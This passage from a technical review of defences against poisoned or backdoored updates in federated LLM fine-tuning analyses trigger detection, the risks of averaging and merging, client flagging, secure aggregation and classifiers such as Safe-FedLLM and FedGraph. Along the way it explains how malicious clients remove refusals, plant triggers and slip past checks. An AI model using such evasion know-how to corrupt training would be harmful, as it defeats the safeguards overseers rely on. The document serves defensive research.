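where $\Theta(dq)$ means a quantity proportional to $dq$, up to constant factors. The number $d$ is the VC dimension of the class of functions that the attacker may use, a measure of how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of inputs to which the functions in the class can assign every possible combination of answers.

The defender tries to rebuild the function without its rare peculiarities. It draws about $1/(5q)$ random inputs, few enough that the sample will usually miss every input on which the attacker changed the function's output, and records the suspect function's outputs. It learns a new function from this data and uses it to predict the output for the suspicious input. It repeats this process many times and flags the input if the majority prediction differs from the suspect function's output.

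This run-time defence works better when triggers are rare, which is when ordinary testing is likely to miss them. Suppose $d$ is 10 billion and the server runs 10,000 test questions. Testing has a 95 percent chance of hitting the trigger only if $q$ is at least about 3 in 10,000, while the run-time defence needs $q$ to be well below one in 10 billion. Neither method gives any assurance in the huge range between those values.

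The general method is also slow, taking exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists for any class of functions that an algorithm can learn efficiently from examples. No efficient defence exists for the class of all circuits of moderate (polynomial) size if one-way functions and strong obfuscation exist. Decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, are a more encouraging case. When all inputs are equally likely, a defender can spot a trigger by evaluating the tree once and checking how many questions led to the answer, because a change that affects very few inputs must sit at the end of an unusually long series. This method uses the model's structure as well as its answers, and Christiano and colleagues hope that similar methods exist for other kinds of model.

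In the game, the attacker must fix the original function before the trigger is drawn at random. If the attacker knew the trigger first, it could choose original and backdoored functions that look equally normal, and the defender could do no better than guess. A malicious client chooses its own trigger, so the theorem gives no guarantee against it.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it, even when the attacker chooses the input. The idea comes from methods for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, and gives wrong answers for a random 15 percent of inputs. To compute 27 + 45, a user picks a random number, say 60, and asks the program for 27 + 60, which is 87, and 45 − 60, which is 85 modulo 100. The user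 then asks for 87 + 85, which gives 72, the right answer.

Each of these three questions looks random, so an error planted at 27 + 45 has no more effect than an error elsewhere. All three answers are right about 61 percent of the time. Repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes a wrong final answer very unlikely. The user doesn't need to know which inputs the program gets wrong.

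Goldwasser and colleagues prove that similar methods work for machine-learning models when the true answers are close to certain simple functions, such as linear functions, polynomials, and functions that depend on only a few inputs. The methods only query the model, and they need no assumptions about how an attacker might have changed it. One version produces an entire clean model, which a server could send to its clients. Another cleans one answer at a time with less computation but, like a trigger detector, has to run alongside the model.

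The assumption about the true answers is the main obstacle for language models. The paper also proves that no such method can work for every distribution of data, so the defender has to know something about the task. Addition works because any sum can be split into random sums whose results combine to give the exact answer. For a request to a chat model, the defender would need random, unrelated requests whose answers together determine whether to help with the original one, and it isn't clear what those would be.

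## From accepted updates to a safe combined model

The argument that the two checks can't guarantee safety assumes, in its fifth step, that harmful behaviour survives averaging and later rounds. The checks provide only indirect evidence on this, because the server tests each model $w_t + \Delta_k$ but releases

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k p_k \Delta_k ,$$

where $p_k$ is client $k$'s share of the average.

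The shares add up to one, so the released model is an average of the tested ones. This average can be unsafe even when every tested model is safe, because the safe weights of a neural network need not form a convex set. In a convex set, every point on a straight line between two members is also a member. Suppose a model has two weights, $a$ and $b$, that both start at zero, and it gives harmful answers whenever $ab$ is above 0.2. One client's update raises $a$ to 1, and another's raises $b$ to 1. The product is zero in both test models, so both pass. In their average, $a$ and $b$ are both 0.5 and the product is 0.25, so the released model gives harmful answers.

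The same example shows how averaging can remove harm. If one malicious client in ten raises both weights to 1 and the other nine leave them at 0, its test model has a product of 1. In the average of all ten, both weights are 0.1 and the product is 0.01.

Small updates combine more predictably than large ones. Over a short distance, the effect of a change is roughly proportional to its size, so the effects of several updates nearly add up. Small harms can therefore accumulate undetected. If every round raised the harmful rate by 0.3 points, a 520-question test would almost never detect the increase from a single round, but after 100 rounds the rate would be 30 points higher. The server can guard against this by comparing each new model with the model from the start of the run as well as the previous round's.

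### How much averaging dilutes harm

Chen and colleagues also varied how many of their ten clients were malicious. All ten took part in every round. With no defence, the planted behaviour appeared in about 10 percent of answers to inputs with the trigger when one client was malicious, 16 percent with two, and 38 percent with three, averaged over five types of attack.

The attacks behind these averages differed widely in their effect. With one malicious client, three of the attacks had no effect, but another produced the planted behaviour 37 percent of the time. Someone who knew that trigger and made ten independent attempts would have a 99 percent chance of succeeding at least once. For one type of attack, the rate was 0 percent with one malicious client, 36 percent with two and 4 percent with three, so results probably vary a lot between training runs.

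A client can try to offset dilution by enlarging its update, but enlarging it too much can break the combined model. When Chen and colleagues doubled the size of the malicious updates, the combined model repeated meaningless strings. A task-performance check on that model would catch this failure.

How much dilution helps over a whole run depends on whether honest training reverses the change. Suppose a malicious client with a tenth of the average moves one weight to 1 each time it trains, while each honest client moves the same weight back towards zero by a fraction $r$. After many rounds the weight settles at

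$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9\,r} .$$

If honest clients undo half of the change in each round, the weight settles at 0.18. If they undo a tenth, it settles at 0.53, and if they undo none of it, the weight approaches 1, as though there were no honest clients. Honest data presumably contain few inputs with the trigger, so honest training may do little to undo a backdoor. But three of Chen and colleagues' attacks had no effect with one malicious client, even though the weight would reach 0.65 after ten rounds if nothing were undone. Either honest training counteracted those attacks, or the behaviour appears only once the change is large enough.

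### Evidence from merged models

Developers often merge separately fine-tuned models by doing arithmetic on their weights, without further training. Merging by plain averaging amounts to one round of FedAvg with a lot of local training, so merging experiments help show how averaging affects safety.

In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small Google chat model, one to refuse harmful requests and the other to sort medical requests into four levels of harmfulness. They then averaged the two copies' parameters, weighting each copy equally.

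| Model | Harm levels judged correctly | Adversarial requests refused | Ordinary requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Trained to judge harm | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Trained to refuse | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Average of the two | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |

The averaged model kept most of the refusals but lost nearly all the ability to judge harm. Tests of the separate models would not have predicted either result. A harmful-output check that counts refusals would have rejected the copy trained to judge harm, even though averaging it in at half weight lowered the refusal rate by only 7 points.

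Choudhary and colleagues attribute the result mainly to the size of the refusal training, which used about 29 times as many examples as the other copy's training and changed each layer's weights four to five times as much. The two sets of weight changes pointed in almost unrelated directions, so they didn't simply cancel out. But size can't explain everything. When both copies trained on the same number of examples, the averaged model still judged only 10.5 percent of harm levels correctly and refused 59 percent of adversarial requests, compared with 77 percent for the copy trained to refuse. The evidence comes from one pair of fine-tuned versions of one small model, but it shows that two clients with equal shares in the average can have very unequal influence.

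Averaging with a less aligned model can also reduce safety. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged two chat models with the base models they came from, in proportions from 10 to 90 percent. As the base models' share grew, scores on ToxiGen, a test of toxic text, fell towards the base models' level, while scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed. The paper argues that any such merge is inherently at least as safe as the base model. That doesn't follow, because it assumes that a merged model's safety always lies between that of the two models combined to make it.

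*Colluding LoRA* (2026) shows that this assumption can fail, because LoRA updates that look harmless individually can make a model unsafe when combined. Checking each update separately can't detect this, however many test questions the server uses, because the harmful behaviour appears only once the updates are combined. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, likewise warns that merged models may show unsafe behaviour that none of the original models had, and that testing every possible input is infeasible.

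The results also depend on how the server combines the updates. *SafeMERGE* (2025) compares several rules on Llama and Qwen models fine-tuned for mathematics or medical questions. Plain averaging gave much the same results as a variant that randomly drops parts of each change. A third rule, TIES, keeps only the largest changes and resolves conflicts over their direction. It made one model safer, but in the other cases it worsened performance and sometimes increased harmfulness. If a server switches from the mean to the median, for example, its earlier safety results may therefore no longer hold.

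### Averaging LoRA's two matrices

With LoRA, the server may not even release an average of the tested models, because many systems average the $B$s and the $A$s separately instead of averaging each client's product $B_iA_i$. Suppose one client sends $B_1 = A_1 = 1$ and another sends $B_2 = A_2 = -1$. Both products are 1, so both test models contain the same change. The averaged factors are both 0, so their product is 0. If that change taught the model to refuse harmful requests, both updates would pass the checks, but the combined model would not contain it.

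Multiplying out the averages for $m$ clients shows where the difference comes from:

$$\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_i B_i\Big)\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_j A_j\Big) = \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_i\sum_j B_iA_j .$$

Only $m$ of these $m^2$ products come from a single client. The rest pair one client's $B$ with another client's $A$, so no client sent them and no check tested them. With ten clients, this is true of 90 of the 100 products.

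This matters less when the clients' matrices are similar. If $\bar B$ and $\bar A$ are the averages, the gap between the average product and the product of the averages is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_i B_iA_i - \bar B\bar A = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i (B_i-\bar B)(A_i-\bar A) .$$

The gap is zero if all clients send the same matrices, and it can grow as the matrices move apart. Honest clients begin each round with the same matrices, so their matrices are unlikely to end up as exact opposites. Singhal, Ponkshe and Vepakomma (2024) measured the gap in *Exact Aggregation for Federated and Efficient Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models* and found that it grew when clients trained for longer between exchanges and shrank as the rounds went on.

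FedEx-LoRA adds the missing difference to the frozen weights, so the combined model contains the exact average of the products. In a test with three clients and one round, Mistral-7B solved 62.6 percent of a set of school mathematics problems with this method and 56.9 percent with separate averaging. Conventional training in one place reached 62.8 percent. Fixing $A$ and letting clients train only $B$ also makes the average exact, but this scored 56.4 percent. These experiments measured accuracy, so they don't show how often separate averaging removes refusals or brings back harmful answers.

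Exact averaging makes the released model an average of the tested models again, but an average of safe models can still be unsafe. FedEx-LoRA also requires the server to have access to each client's matrices, because the server can't compute the missing difference from the sum of the $A$s and the sum of the $B$s alone. Keeping $A$ fixed avoids this problem because the server then needs only the sum of the $B$s.

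### Client sampling and repeated rounds

When the server draws only some of the clients in each round, how much honest updates dilute harmful ones depends on the draw. In Ye and colleagues' set-up, three of the ten clients are malicious and the server draws three per round, which gives 120 possible draws. About 71 percent of these include at least one malicious client, and 18 percent (22 draws) have a malicious majority. One draw consists entirely of malicious clients, which leaves no honest updates to dilute the harm. A run of 100 rounds has a 57 percent chance of including that draw at least once.

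Drawing more clients makes a malicious majority rarer. If 30 percent of a very large population is malicious and the server draws 30 clients at random each round, malicious clients form a majority in about 0.6 percent of rounds.

Over repeated rounds, the server has more chances to catch a malicious client but also raises more false alarms, as in the earlier example with a 7 percent detection rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the checks flag each malicious client in 10 percent of rounds and each honest client in 2 percent, that every client takes part in every round, and that all results are independent. After 20 rounds, the checks will have flagged about 88 percent of malicious clients and 33 percent of honest ones at least once.

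With three malicious and seven honest clients, the server will have flagged an average of 2.6 malicious and 2.3 honest clients at least once. If it excluded every flagged client, nearly half of those excluded would be honest. If it waited for a second flag, it would exclude 6 percent of honest clients and 61 percent of malicious ones. If the server draws only three of the ten clients each round, it tests each client about six times and has a 46 percent chance of flagging a given malicious client at least once, compared with 11 percent for an honest one.

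Even a successful detection may come late. If a malicious client has a 10 percent chance of being flagged each round, it gets nine updates accepted on average before its first flag. Excluding the client doesn't remove those updates from the global model, and it only helps later rounds if the client can't return under a new name.

As in that earlier example, independence is doubtful, especially if the server uses the same judge or the same questions in every round. Suppose half of the malicious clients each have a 20 percent chance of being flagged in each round, while the other half are never flagged. The average rate is still 10 percent, but after 20 rounds the server has flagged only 49 percent of malicious clients, and further rounds catch almost no more.

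False alarms can cluster in the same way. If a tenth of honest clients each have a 20 percent chance of a false alarm per round and the rest have none, the average is still 2 percent. Waiting for a second flag then does little to protect those clients, because 93 percent of them will have at least two flags after 20 rounds. They are likely to be the ones with unusual data.

Xhemrishi, Graell i Amat and Pejo (2025), in *Detect & Score*, provide some evidence that the value of repeating a test depends on what changes between repetitions. They tested groups of clients over many rounds of training an image classifier. Testing the same groups every round brought no improvement, so they changed the groups between rounds. A server checking for harmful outputs could similarly draw new questions each time and alternate between judges with different weaknesses.

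### Testing the combined model

The server can also test $w_{t+1}$ before sending it out. This catches harm that arises only when updates are combined, and it takes one test per round instead of one per client. The server should test the exact model it will release. In DiLoCo, for instance, it should test after applying momentum, which also changes the weights. In federated learning, the server has to test every round because clients receive each new global model and can keep a copy.

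The main drawback is that a failed test doesn't identify the client responsible. The server can reject the whole round, but that also discards the honest clients' work. If the test caught every malicious update in Ye and colleagues' set-up, the server would keep only 29 percent of rounds, or none if all ten clients took part every time. A malicious client could therefore stop the training just by sending updates that make the test fail.

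If the server can see each client's update, it can find the cause of harmful output by leaving out one client at a time and testing the model built from the rest, much as Fang and colleagues did with error rates. When two updates are harmful only together, leaving out either one makes the model safe, so the server can identify both. Finding the cause is harder when several clients each cause the same harm, because the model stays unsafe whichever one the server leaves out. The server could instead test every combination of clients, but ten clients would require 1,023 tests. Dilution also makes each client's effect harder to measure. If leaving out a client changes the harmful rate by 3 percentage points, a reliable comparison takes thousands of questions, as the earlier calculation showed.

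### When the server can't see single updates

Secure aggregation prevents checks on individual clients' updates. Updates can reveal private information about a client's training data, so clients may hide theirs with random numbers that cancel out in the total. Suppose two clients want to send 2 and 5, and agree on the secret number 40. The first adds 40 and sends 42, while the second subtracts 40 and sends −35. The server adds the two messages and gets the correct total, 7, without learning either client's value. Real systems use large secret numbers and wrap-around arithmetic, so each message looks random.

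The server can still test the combined model, and it can test groups of clients to get some information about who caused a failure. FedGT, an earlier method by some of the same researchers as *Detect & Score*, puts each client in several overlapping groups and shows the server each group's combined update. Xhemrishi and colleagues illustrate it with five clients in three groups: clients 1, 3 and 4; clients 2, 4 and 5; and clients 1, 4 and 5. If the first and third groups fail and the second passes, client 1 is the only client who could have caused both failures alone. But if all three fail, the cause could be client 4 alone or clients 1 and 2 together.

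Xhemrishi and colleagues combined group testing with a second method, which gives clients higher scores when their group's model performs better than other groups' models. The table shows results for an image classifier with 15 clients. The F1 score is 1 when a method flags every malicious client and no honest ones, and it falls when the method misses malicious clients or flags honest ones.

| Malicious clients | Group tests, similar data | Group tests, varied data | Group comparisons, similar data | Group comparisons, varied data |
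|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| 7 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

Both methods worked almost perfectly when clients had similar data and much less well when they didn't. Harmful clients may be even harder to identify in language model training, because clients' data vary and other members of a group would dilute the harmful answers the server is looking for. Group tests also reduce privacy somewhat. Grouping hides each client's update within a round, but a client's model changes little between rounds late in training, so combining results from several rounds may reveal more than intended.

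With a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof, a client can convince the server that its hidden update meets some condition while revealing nothing else. Proving that the update is below a certain size would prevent one client from overwhelming the average, but a small update can still remove refusals. To prove that the update passes the harmful-output check, the client would have to prove that it ran the updated model correctly on every question and applied the judge correctly to every answer. It would also have to commit to the update before seeing the questions, and the server would need new questions every round. Even then, the proof would establish only that the update passed the check, so an update with a hidden trigger could still get through.

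Homomorphic encryption lets the server compute on encrypted numbers. Xhemrishi and colleagues consider it practical for simple scores, such as how similar a client's update is to the combined one. They also think it could feasibly measure how much the global model's performance changes when the server leaves one client out, which is a form of the task-performance check. But a model with 7 billion weights needs billions of multiplications for every word piece it generates, and encryption makes each one far slower. Lu, Dai and colleagues caution in *Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models* (2023) that homomorphic encryption restricts which calculations are possible and adds enough computing time to matter.

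### Models split between participants

In pipeline training, which the Pluralis-8B run used, each participant holds only one stage of the model, so no participant has a complete model that the server could prompt. Text enters at the first stage, and each participant sends its results to the next. Corrections then travel back through the stages so that every participant can adjust its layers.

Lu and colleagues explain why defences from federated learning don't transfer easily to training with a single pipeline. A federated server can compare many updates to the same model, but a single pipeline has only one participant at each stage, so there is nothing to compare. The next participant can't tell whether the numbers it receives are correct. Lu and colleagues propose repeating some of the computation on other machines to detect tampering, which takes extra memory and slows training.

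Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues at Pluralis (2026) avoid the duplicate work in *SENTINEL*, which places trusted machines between the stages and runs several copies of each stage in parallel. These machines keep a running average of the numbers that pass between stages and flag participants whose numbers differ too much from it. A moderate deviation counts as one violation, and five violations lead to a ban, but a long run of normal behaviour reduces the count. An extreme deviation leads to an immediate ban.

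The method worked well against the attacks it was designed for, which try to disrupt training. Dolatabadi and colleagues report F1 scores above 0.9 in runs with models of up to 4 billion weights and up to 176 participants. They assume that most participants at each stage are honest, that honest participants run the first and last layers, and that all participants are honest while the system learns what normal numbers look like. Some weak attacks escaped detection, but they raised the model's loss only slightly. Dolatabadi and colleagues also prove that undetected participants have a negligible effect on whether training converges. Like Zeno's theorem, this result covers only the training loss, not refusals.

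An operator can periodically assemble the stages and run both checks on the complete model. If the model fails, finding the cause is even harder than in federated learning, because a participant who sends false corrections changes the layers that other participants hold. The harmful change may therefore be in the weights of an honest participant.

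## What other defences add

Some defences examine an update's weights or the examples behind it, so unlike the two checks, they don't depend on choosing test questions that expose the harm. Another approach lets some harm into the combined model and retrains it afterwards.

### Comparing updates with one another

Robust aggregation replaces the plain average with a rule that gives extreme updates less influence. Suppose again that nine clients raise a weight by 0.02 and a tenth lowers it by 0.18, so the average change is zero. The median of the ten changes is 0.02, and so is the trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values before averaging. Krum compares whole updates and keeps the one with the smallest total squared distance to its nearest neighbours.

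All three rules work best when harmful updates are far from honest ones. Ye and colleagues tested them and three other methods with three malicious clients in ten. One of the other methods, DnC, removes updates that stand out along the direction in which the updates vary most. The table shows the share of answers that string matching classified as safe. Without malicious clients, that share was 82.88 percent for LMSYS-Chat and 79.04 percent for WildChat.

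| Honest data | Malicious data | FedAvg | Median | Trimmed mean | Krum | DnC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat | BeaverTails | 49.81% | 48.65% | 45.96% | 55.38% | 55.96% |
| LMSYS-Chat | Machine-written | 43.27% | 48.27% | 41.92% | 50.38% | 49.04% |
| WildChat | BeaverTails | 38.65% | 41.35% | 41.35% | 40.00% | 41.15% |
| WildChat | Machine-written | 30.58% | 40.00% | 31.92% | 39.04% | 45.58% |

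The paper's abstract says existing defences bring an improvement of at most 4 percent, but these results include larger gains. In the last row, DnC beats plain averaging by 15 points. Ye and colleagues reported that result in the paper's first version, and they repeated both the result and the abstract's claim in the ICLR 2025 version. They also added a test with two malicious clients in ten, where DnC gains almost 21 points. Gains on MD-Judge are smaller, but the largest in the main tables is still 5.4 points.

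The paper's broader conclusion still holds after the correction. In the main tables, every rule recovered less than a third of the safety lost to the attack. With only one malicious client in ten, Krum and DnC left the model about 7 points less safe than plain averaging.

The server drew only three clients per round, which may explain part of this failure. Krum's mathematical guarantee requires at least five clients to withstand one malicious client, and a median of three values offers little protection when two come from malicious clients.

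How much a defence helps also depends on the model. In similar tests in *Safe-FedLLM*, with 30 percent malicious clients, the older methods helped Qwen2.5-7B much more than Llama3.1-8B. One of them, FLAME, drops updates that point in unusual directions, shrinks large ones and adds random noise. With LMSYS-Chat and machine-written harmful data, it raised Qwen's MD-Judge score from 31 to 69 percent, compared with 97 percent without malicious clients. It raised Llama's score by less than 3 points.

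A filter can also increase the malicious share of the average by removing honest updates at a higher rate than malicious ones. Chen and colleagues tested FLAME against backdoors that make a model write negatively, with four malicious clients out of ten. FLAME flagged between 8 and 31 percent of malicious updates, depending on the type of attack, and between 40 and 61 percent of honest ones. If a filter removes half of the six honest clients' updates and a fifth of the four malicious clients' updates, the malicious share of the average rises from 40 to about 52 percent.

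Chen and colleagues also tried adding heavy random noise to the updates. This blocked all five types of attack, but the resulting model wrote nonsense.

### A classifier for LoRA updates

*Safe-FedLLM* uses labelled examples to teach a small classifier, or probe, what a harmful update looks like. The probe examines the LoRA matrices $B$ in the model's first layer. Let $x$ be a list of the changes in all their entries since the client began its local training, and let $\tilde x = x / \lVert x \rVert$ be the same list rescaled to length 1. The probe's estimate of the probability that the update is malicious is

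$$s = \sigma(v \cdot \tilde x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

Each number in the vector $v$ sets how strongly the matching entry of the update counts as evidence of harm or honesty. The defender fits $v$ and the constant $b$ before federated training starts, then keeps them fixed. An update that scores 0.8 or more counts as malicious. Because of the rescaling, the score depends on the update's direction, not its size.

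The server uses these scores to give each client a trust weight $u_k$ between 0 and 1, and combines the updates as

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k u_k}{\sum_j n_j u_j}\, \Delta_k .$$

Only the ratios between trust weights affect the average. If a round had only three clients, all malicious and with equally small weights, each would still contribute a third of the average. The server therefore skips any round in which the mean trust weight is below 0.2.

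The paper compares three ways of setting the trust weight:

- **Every step.** The probe scores the client's LoRA matrices after each of ten training steps. The trust weight is roughly the share of steps that look honest, with older rounds counting for less.
- **Final update.** The probe scores only the finished update, and the server averages the resulting weights over the rounds in which the client took part.
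- **Shadow copy.** The client trains a second set of LoRA matrices that never enters the shared model, and the probe scores each step of that training. If a share $\rho$ of the steps looks malicious, the trust weight is $(1-\rho)^7$, so one suspicious step in ten lowers it to 0.48.

The table shows the percentage of answers judged safe when three in ten clients are malicious, with LMSYS-Chat as the honest data and BeaverTails as the malicious data. Multi-Krum is a version of Krum that keeps several updates instead of one.

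| Method | Llama3.1-8B, string matching | Llama3.1-8B, MD-Judge | Qwen2.5-7B, string matching | Qwen2.5-7B, MD-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No malicious clients | 90.77 | 75.77 | 97.69 | 96.15 |
| FedAvg | 51.73 | 14.81 | 60.77 | 44.23 |
| Multi-Krum | 60.19 | 20.58 | 72.88 | 59.04 |
| DnC | 60.00 | 16.92 | 80.58 | 67.12 |
| Probe, every step | 88.85 | 76.35 | 70.38 | 58.46 |
| Probe, final update | 84.42 | 65.96 | 69.04 | 56.73 |
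| Probe, shadow copy | 91.92 | 77.12 | 97.88 | 96.92 |

On Llama3.1-8B, every version of the probe recovers most of the lost safety. On Qwen2.5-7B, only the shadow-copy version does, and the other two versions do worse than Multi-Krum and DnC. Those two versions do better on Qwen2.5-7B with the other three combinations of data, though the final-update version still falls well short of the safety level without an attack in two of them.

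Unlike Krum, the probe doesn't need an honest majority, because it checks each update separately. When half of the clients were malicious, the final-update version still kept Llama's string-matching score at 91 percent with the data in the table. It did worse with WildChat and BeaverTails, where MD-Judge classified 37 percent of answers as safe, compared with 54 percent without malicious clients.

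The shadow copy's excellent results depend on the client's cooperation. The client trains the copy on its own machine, and the paper doesn't describe how the server could verify that the copy and the real update come from the same data. The every-step version also depends on the client, because the server normally receives only the finished update, not the earlier steps. Without extra evidence from its clients, a server that doesn't trust them can use only the final-update version. The relevant string-matching scores are therefore 84 percent for Llama and 69 percent for Qwen, not 92 and 98 percent. Software verification like that in the Pluralis run might make the shadow copy more trustworthy.

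A malicious client can still do some harm after the final-update version detects it, because the trust-weight formula never reduces a client's weight to zero. Even an update with the maximum score of 1 keeps a trust weight of 0.13, compared with 0.99 for a score of 0. At these weights, one malicious client in a round with two honest ones would still contribute about 6 percent of the average, and two malicious clients with one honest one would contribute about 21 percent. The shadow copy can reduce a client's weight to zero.

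On Llama3.1-8B, the final-update version flagged every malicious update in all 16 combinations of data and malicious share, but it also flagged between 2.5 and 17 percent of the honest updates. The percentages are consistent with a test of 60 updates per combination, which would mean roughly 360 malicious updates in total. This is good evidence that the probe can recognise the kinds of attack it was trained on.

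### What the probe has to know in advance

The test did not include an unfamiliar kind of attack. The labelled updates came from simulated training that used the same settings as the real run and other examples from the same datasets. The malicious clients also did not try to avoid the probe. An update that removes refusals in a different way, or an honest update from a hospital's data, might not resemble either group the probe was trained to separate.

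The experiments also measured only harm that needs no trigger. In principle, a probe could detect a backdoor without the server knowing the trigger, because the probe examines weights instead of answers. But it would first need examples of backdoored updates, and detecting those wouldn't guarantee that it could detect other kinds of backdoor. The weight-based detectors that Khilar describes also did much worse on larger models.

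The probe also requires every client to start from the same random values of $A$ as the simulation. With plain gradient descent, the first training step changes $B$ by

$$-\eta\, G A^{\top} ,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the full weight matrix. Suppose that $A$ is 1 for one client and −1 for another, and that both train on the same example. Their $B$s move in opposite directions, but the products $BA$ are the same. A probe that sees only $B$ would therefore find opposite updates where the models have learned the same thing. The server can send every client the same starting matrices, but the paper warns that this consistency may be hard to guarantee in practice. A probe for one base model may also work poorly on another.

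The updates change during a run, and the probe becomes less precise. The every-step and final-update versions therefore stop revising the trust weights after 20 of the 100 rounds, so a client whose behaviour changes later keeps the weight it was given in those first rounds. The shadow copy avoids this by training separately from the global model, but it doubles the number of weights the client trains and raises graphics memory use from about 21 to 41 gigabytes. All three versions added only five minutes to a run of two and a half hours.

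### Why raw similarity can miss a difference

Ye and colleagues found that honest and malicious updates look much the same, while *Safe-FedLLM* reports that a simple classifier can separate them. Both findings can be correct. Ye and colleagues gave ten clients data from five sources, two of them harmful, and measured the cosine similarity between each pair of updates. Cosine similarity is 1 when two updates point in the same direction and 0 when their directions are unrelated. The harmful updates didn't form a group, and Krum, which relies on distances between updates, excluded two honest clients.

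Cosine similarity treats all entries of an update alike, so noise in the other entries can hide a difference confined to a few. Suppose that each update has 1,000 entries of random noise with a typical size of 1, plus one entry that is +5 for malicious clients and −5 for honest ones. The average similarity is 0.024 between two malicious or two honest updates, and −0.024 between a malicious update and an honest one. Random noise shifts each similarity by about 0.031, so a chart of all the similarities would show no clear groups. A classifier that has learned which entry matters would identify every malicious update correctly, with no false alarms.

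The classifier can learn this only from labelled examples. *Safe-FedLLM* plots honest and malicious updates in separate clusters, but its plotting method uses the labels to find a direction that separates the two groups. Updates have so many entries that such a direction may exist by chance. The classifier's scores on updates outside its training data are better evidence that the groups differ.

The timing also differs. Ye and colleagues compared updates in round 100, while the probe works best early in a run. The two papers also mainly use different models. Nobody has measured how much each of these factors contributes to the different findings.

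### Looking for clients that agree too much

Chen and colleagues suggest that malicious clients may give themselves away by resembling one another, because they all train the model to do the same thing. Their defence, FedGraph, works as follows in each round:

1. Measure the cosine similarity between every two updates, and link two clients if it is above 0.8.
2. Describe each client by three numbers: how many links it has, how often it lies on the shortest path between two other clients, and how close it is to all the others.
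3. Look for a group of more than half the clients with similar numbers.
4. Leave the clients outside that group out of the average.

FedGraph is a defence that needs no labelled examples or test questions. With ten clients, four of them malicious, it caught 95.5 percent of malicious updates and wrongly removed 2.33 percent of honest ones, averaged over five types of attack that make LLaMA2-7B-Chat write negatively. It did less well when the data varied strongly between clients, catching 85 percent of malicious updates and removing 5 percent of honest ones.

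According to the paper's abstract, FedGraph consistently reduces attack success to below 10 percent, but several results are higher. In the attack meant to make LLaMA2 answer harmful requests, a trigger that states the year still worked 21 percent of the time. In the attack meant to make the model refuse ordinary requests, two types of trigger worked 15 and 18 percent of the time. Mistral-7B answered 18 percent of harmful requests with the year trigger and 14 percent without it.

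Attacks on a task that classifies film reviews as positive or negative had success rates of 29 to 50 percent even with the defence. The models also gave the attacker's preferred answer in 30 to 50 percent of cases without the trigger, so most of the apparent success probably reflects ordinary mistakes.

FedGraph keeps the largest group of clients with similar updates, so it needs an honest majority. With ten clients, that group must have at least six members. If six clients were malicious and sent similar updates, FedGraph could keep them and remove the honest ones. The server must also be able to read each client's update individually, so FedGraph doesn't work with ordinary secure aggregation. With 50 clients, the server has to compare 1,225 pairs of updates, which made each round about 20 percent longer in a test with very short local training.

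### What happens with one malicious client

FedGraph looks for similarity between attackers, so that signal is missing when there is only one. The paper gives two examples of what may happen then, each with six honest clients. In the first, the honest clients are all linked to one another, and a lone attacker stands out because it has no links. In the second, none of the honest clients are linked, so the attacker looks like the rest. Detecting a lone attacker therefore depends on how similar the honest clients are, and an honest client with unusual data could stand out in the same way.

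Chen and colleagues found that FedGraph caught a lone attacker in only 30 to 40 percent of cases and wrongly removed 8 to 14 percent of honest updates. With nine honest clients, it therefore removed about three honest updates for every malicious one.

The defence missed most of the malicious updates, yet the planted behaviour appeared at most 1 percent of the time. For three of the five types of attack, this is weak evidence that the defence works, because a lone attacker had no effect under plain averaging either. For the other two, the defence cut the success rate from 13 to 0 percent and from 37 to 1 percent. These reductions are surprisingly large given how many malicious updates it missed.

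One possible explanation is that the behaviour appears only after a large enough change. In the earlier example, the weight reaches 0.65 after ten malicious updates. If the server rejected four of them, the weight would reach only 0.47, which might be too little to produce the behaviour. Random variation between training runs could also explain the result.

Chen and colleagues argue that attackers face a trade-off, because a smaller group is harder to detect but has less effect on the model. Their results show that a larger group can sometimes escape detection too. With three malicious clients, FedGraph detected only 17 percent of malicious updates in the attack that uses the year as its trigger, and the planted behaviour appeared 34 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent without the defence. With four, it detected more than 90 percent of the same type of update. Similarity between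 malicious updates is therefore a useful but unreliable signal, even when clients do nothing to hide it.

### Filtering the training data

An honest client can send a harmful update if someone has tampered with its data. *ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies this case. For example, a company might train on conversations with its users, and some users might submit examples that plant a backdoor. In the paper's experiments, the backdoor began to appear when about 2 percent of the training examples were poisoned.

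Defences that look for unusual clients work poorly here because every client may have some poisoned data. Zhao and colleagues therefore have each client filter its own examples before training. The client calculates how each example would change part of the model's last layer, then uses a transformation similar to the one in JPEG compression to separate broad patterns in that change from fine detail. Poisoned examples tend to group together because they all train the model to link the same trigger to the same answer.

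A single client may have too few examples to find these groups reliably, or so many poisoned ones that they form the largest group. Each client therefore sends the server the average of its largest group, which doesn't correspond to any real example. The server groups these averages and sends back the centre of the largest group. Each client adds this centre to its own data, groups the examples again and keeps only those grouped with the centre.

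The main tests used 25 clients, with 10 percent of each client's data poisoned. Across four question-answering datasets and four types of trigger, the filter found between 92 and 100 percent of the poisoned examples, and the attack success rate fell to zero in all 16 cases. Without a defence, the rate ranged from 21 to nearly 100 percent. On one dataset, an earlier filter that each client ran alone found only 68 to 83 percent of the poisoned examples. The new filter also removes some clean examples, which made up about a quarter of the data it removed in its weakest case.

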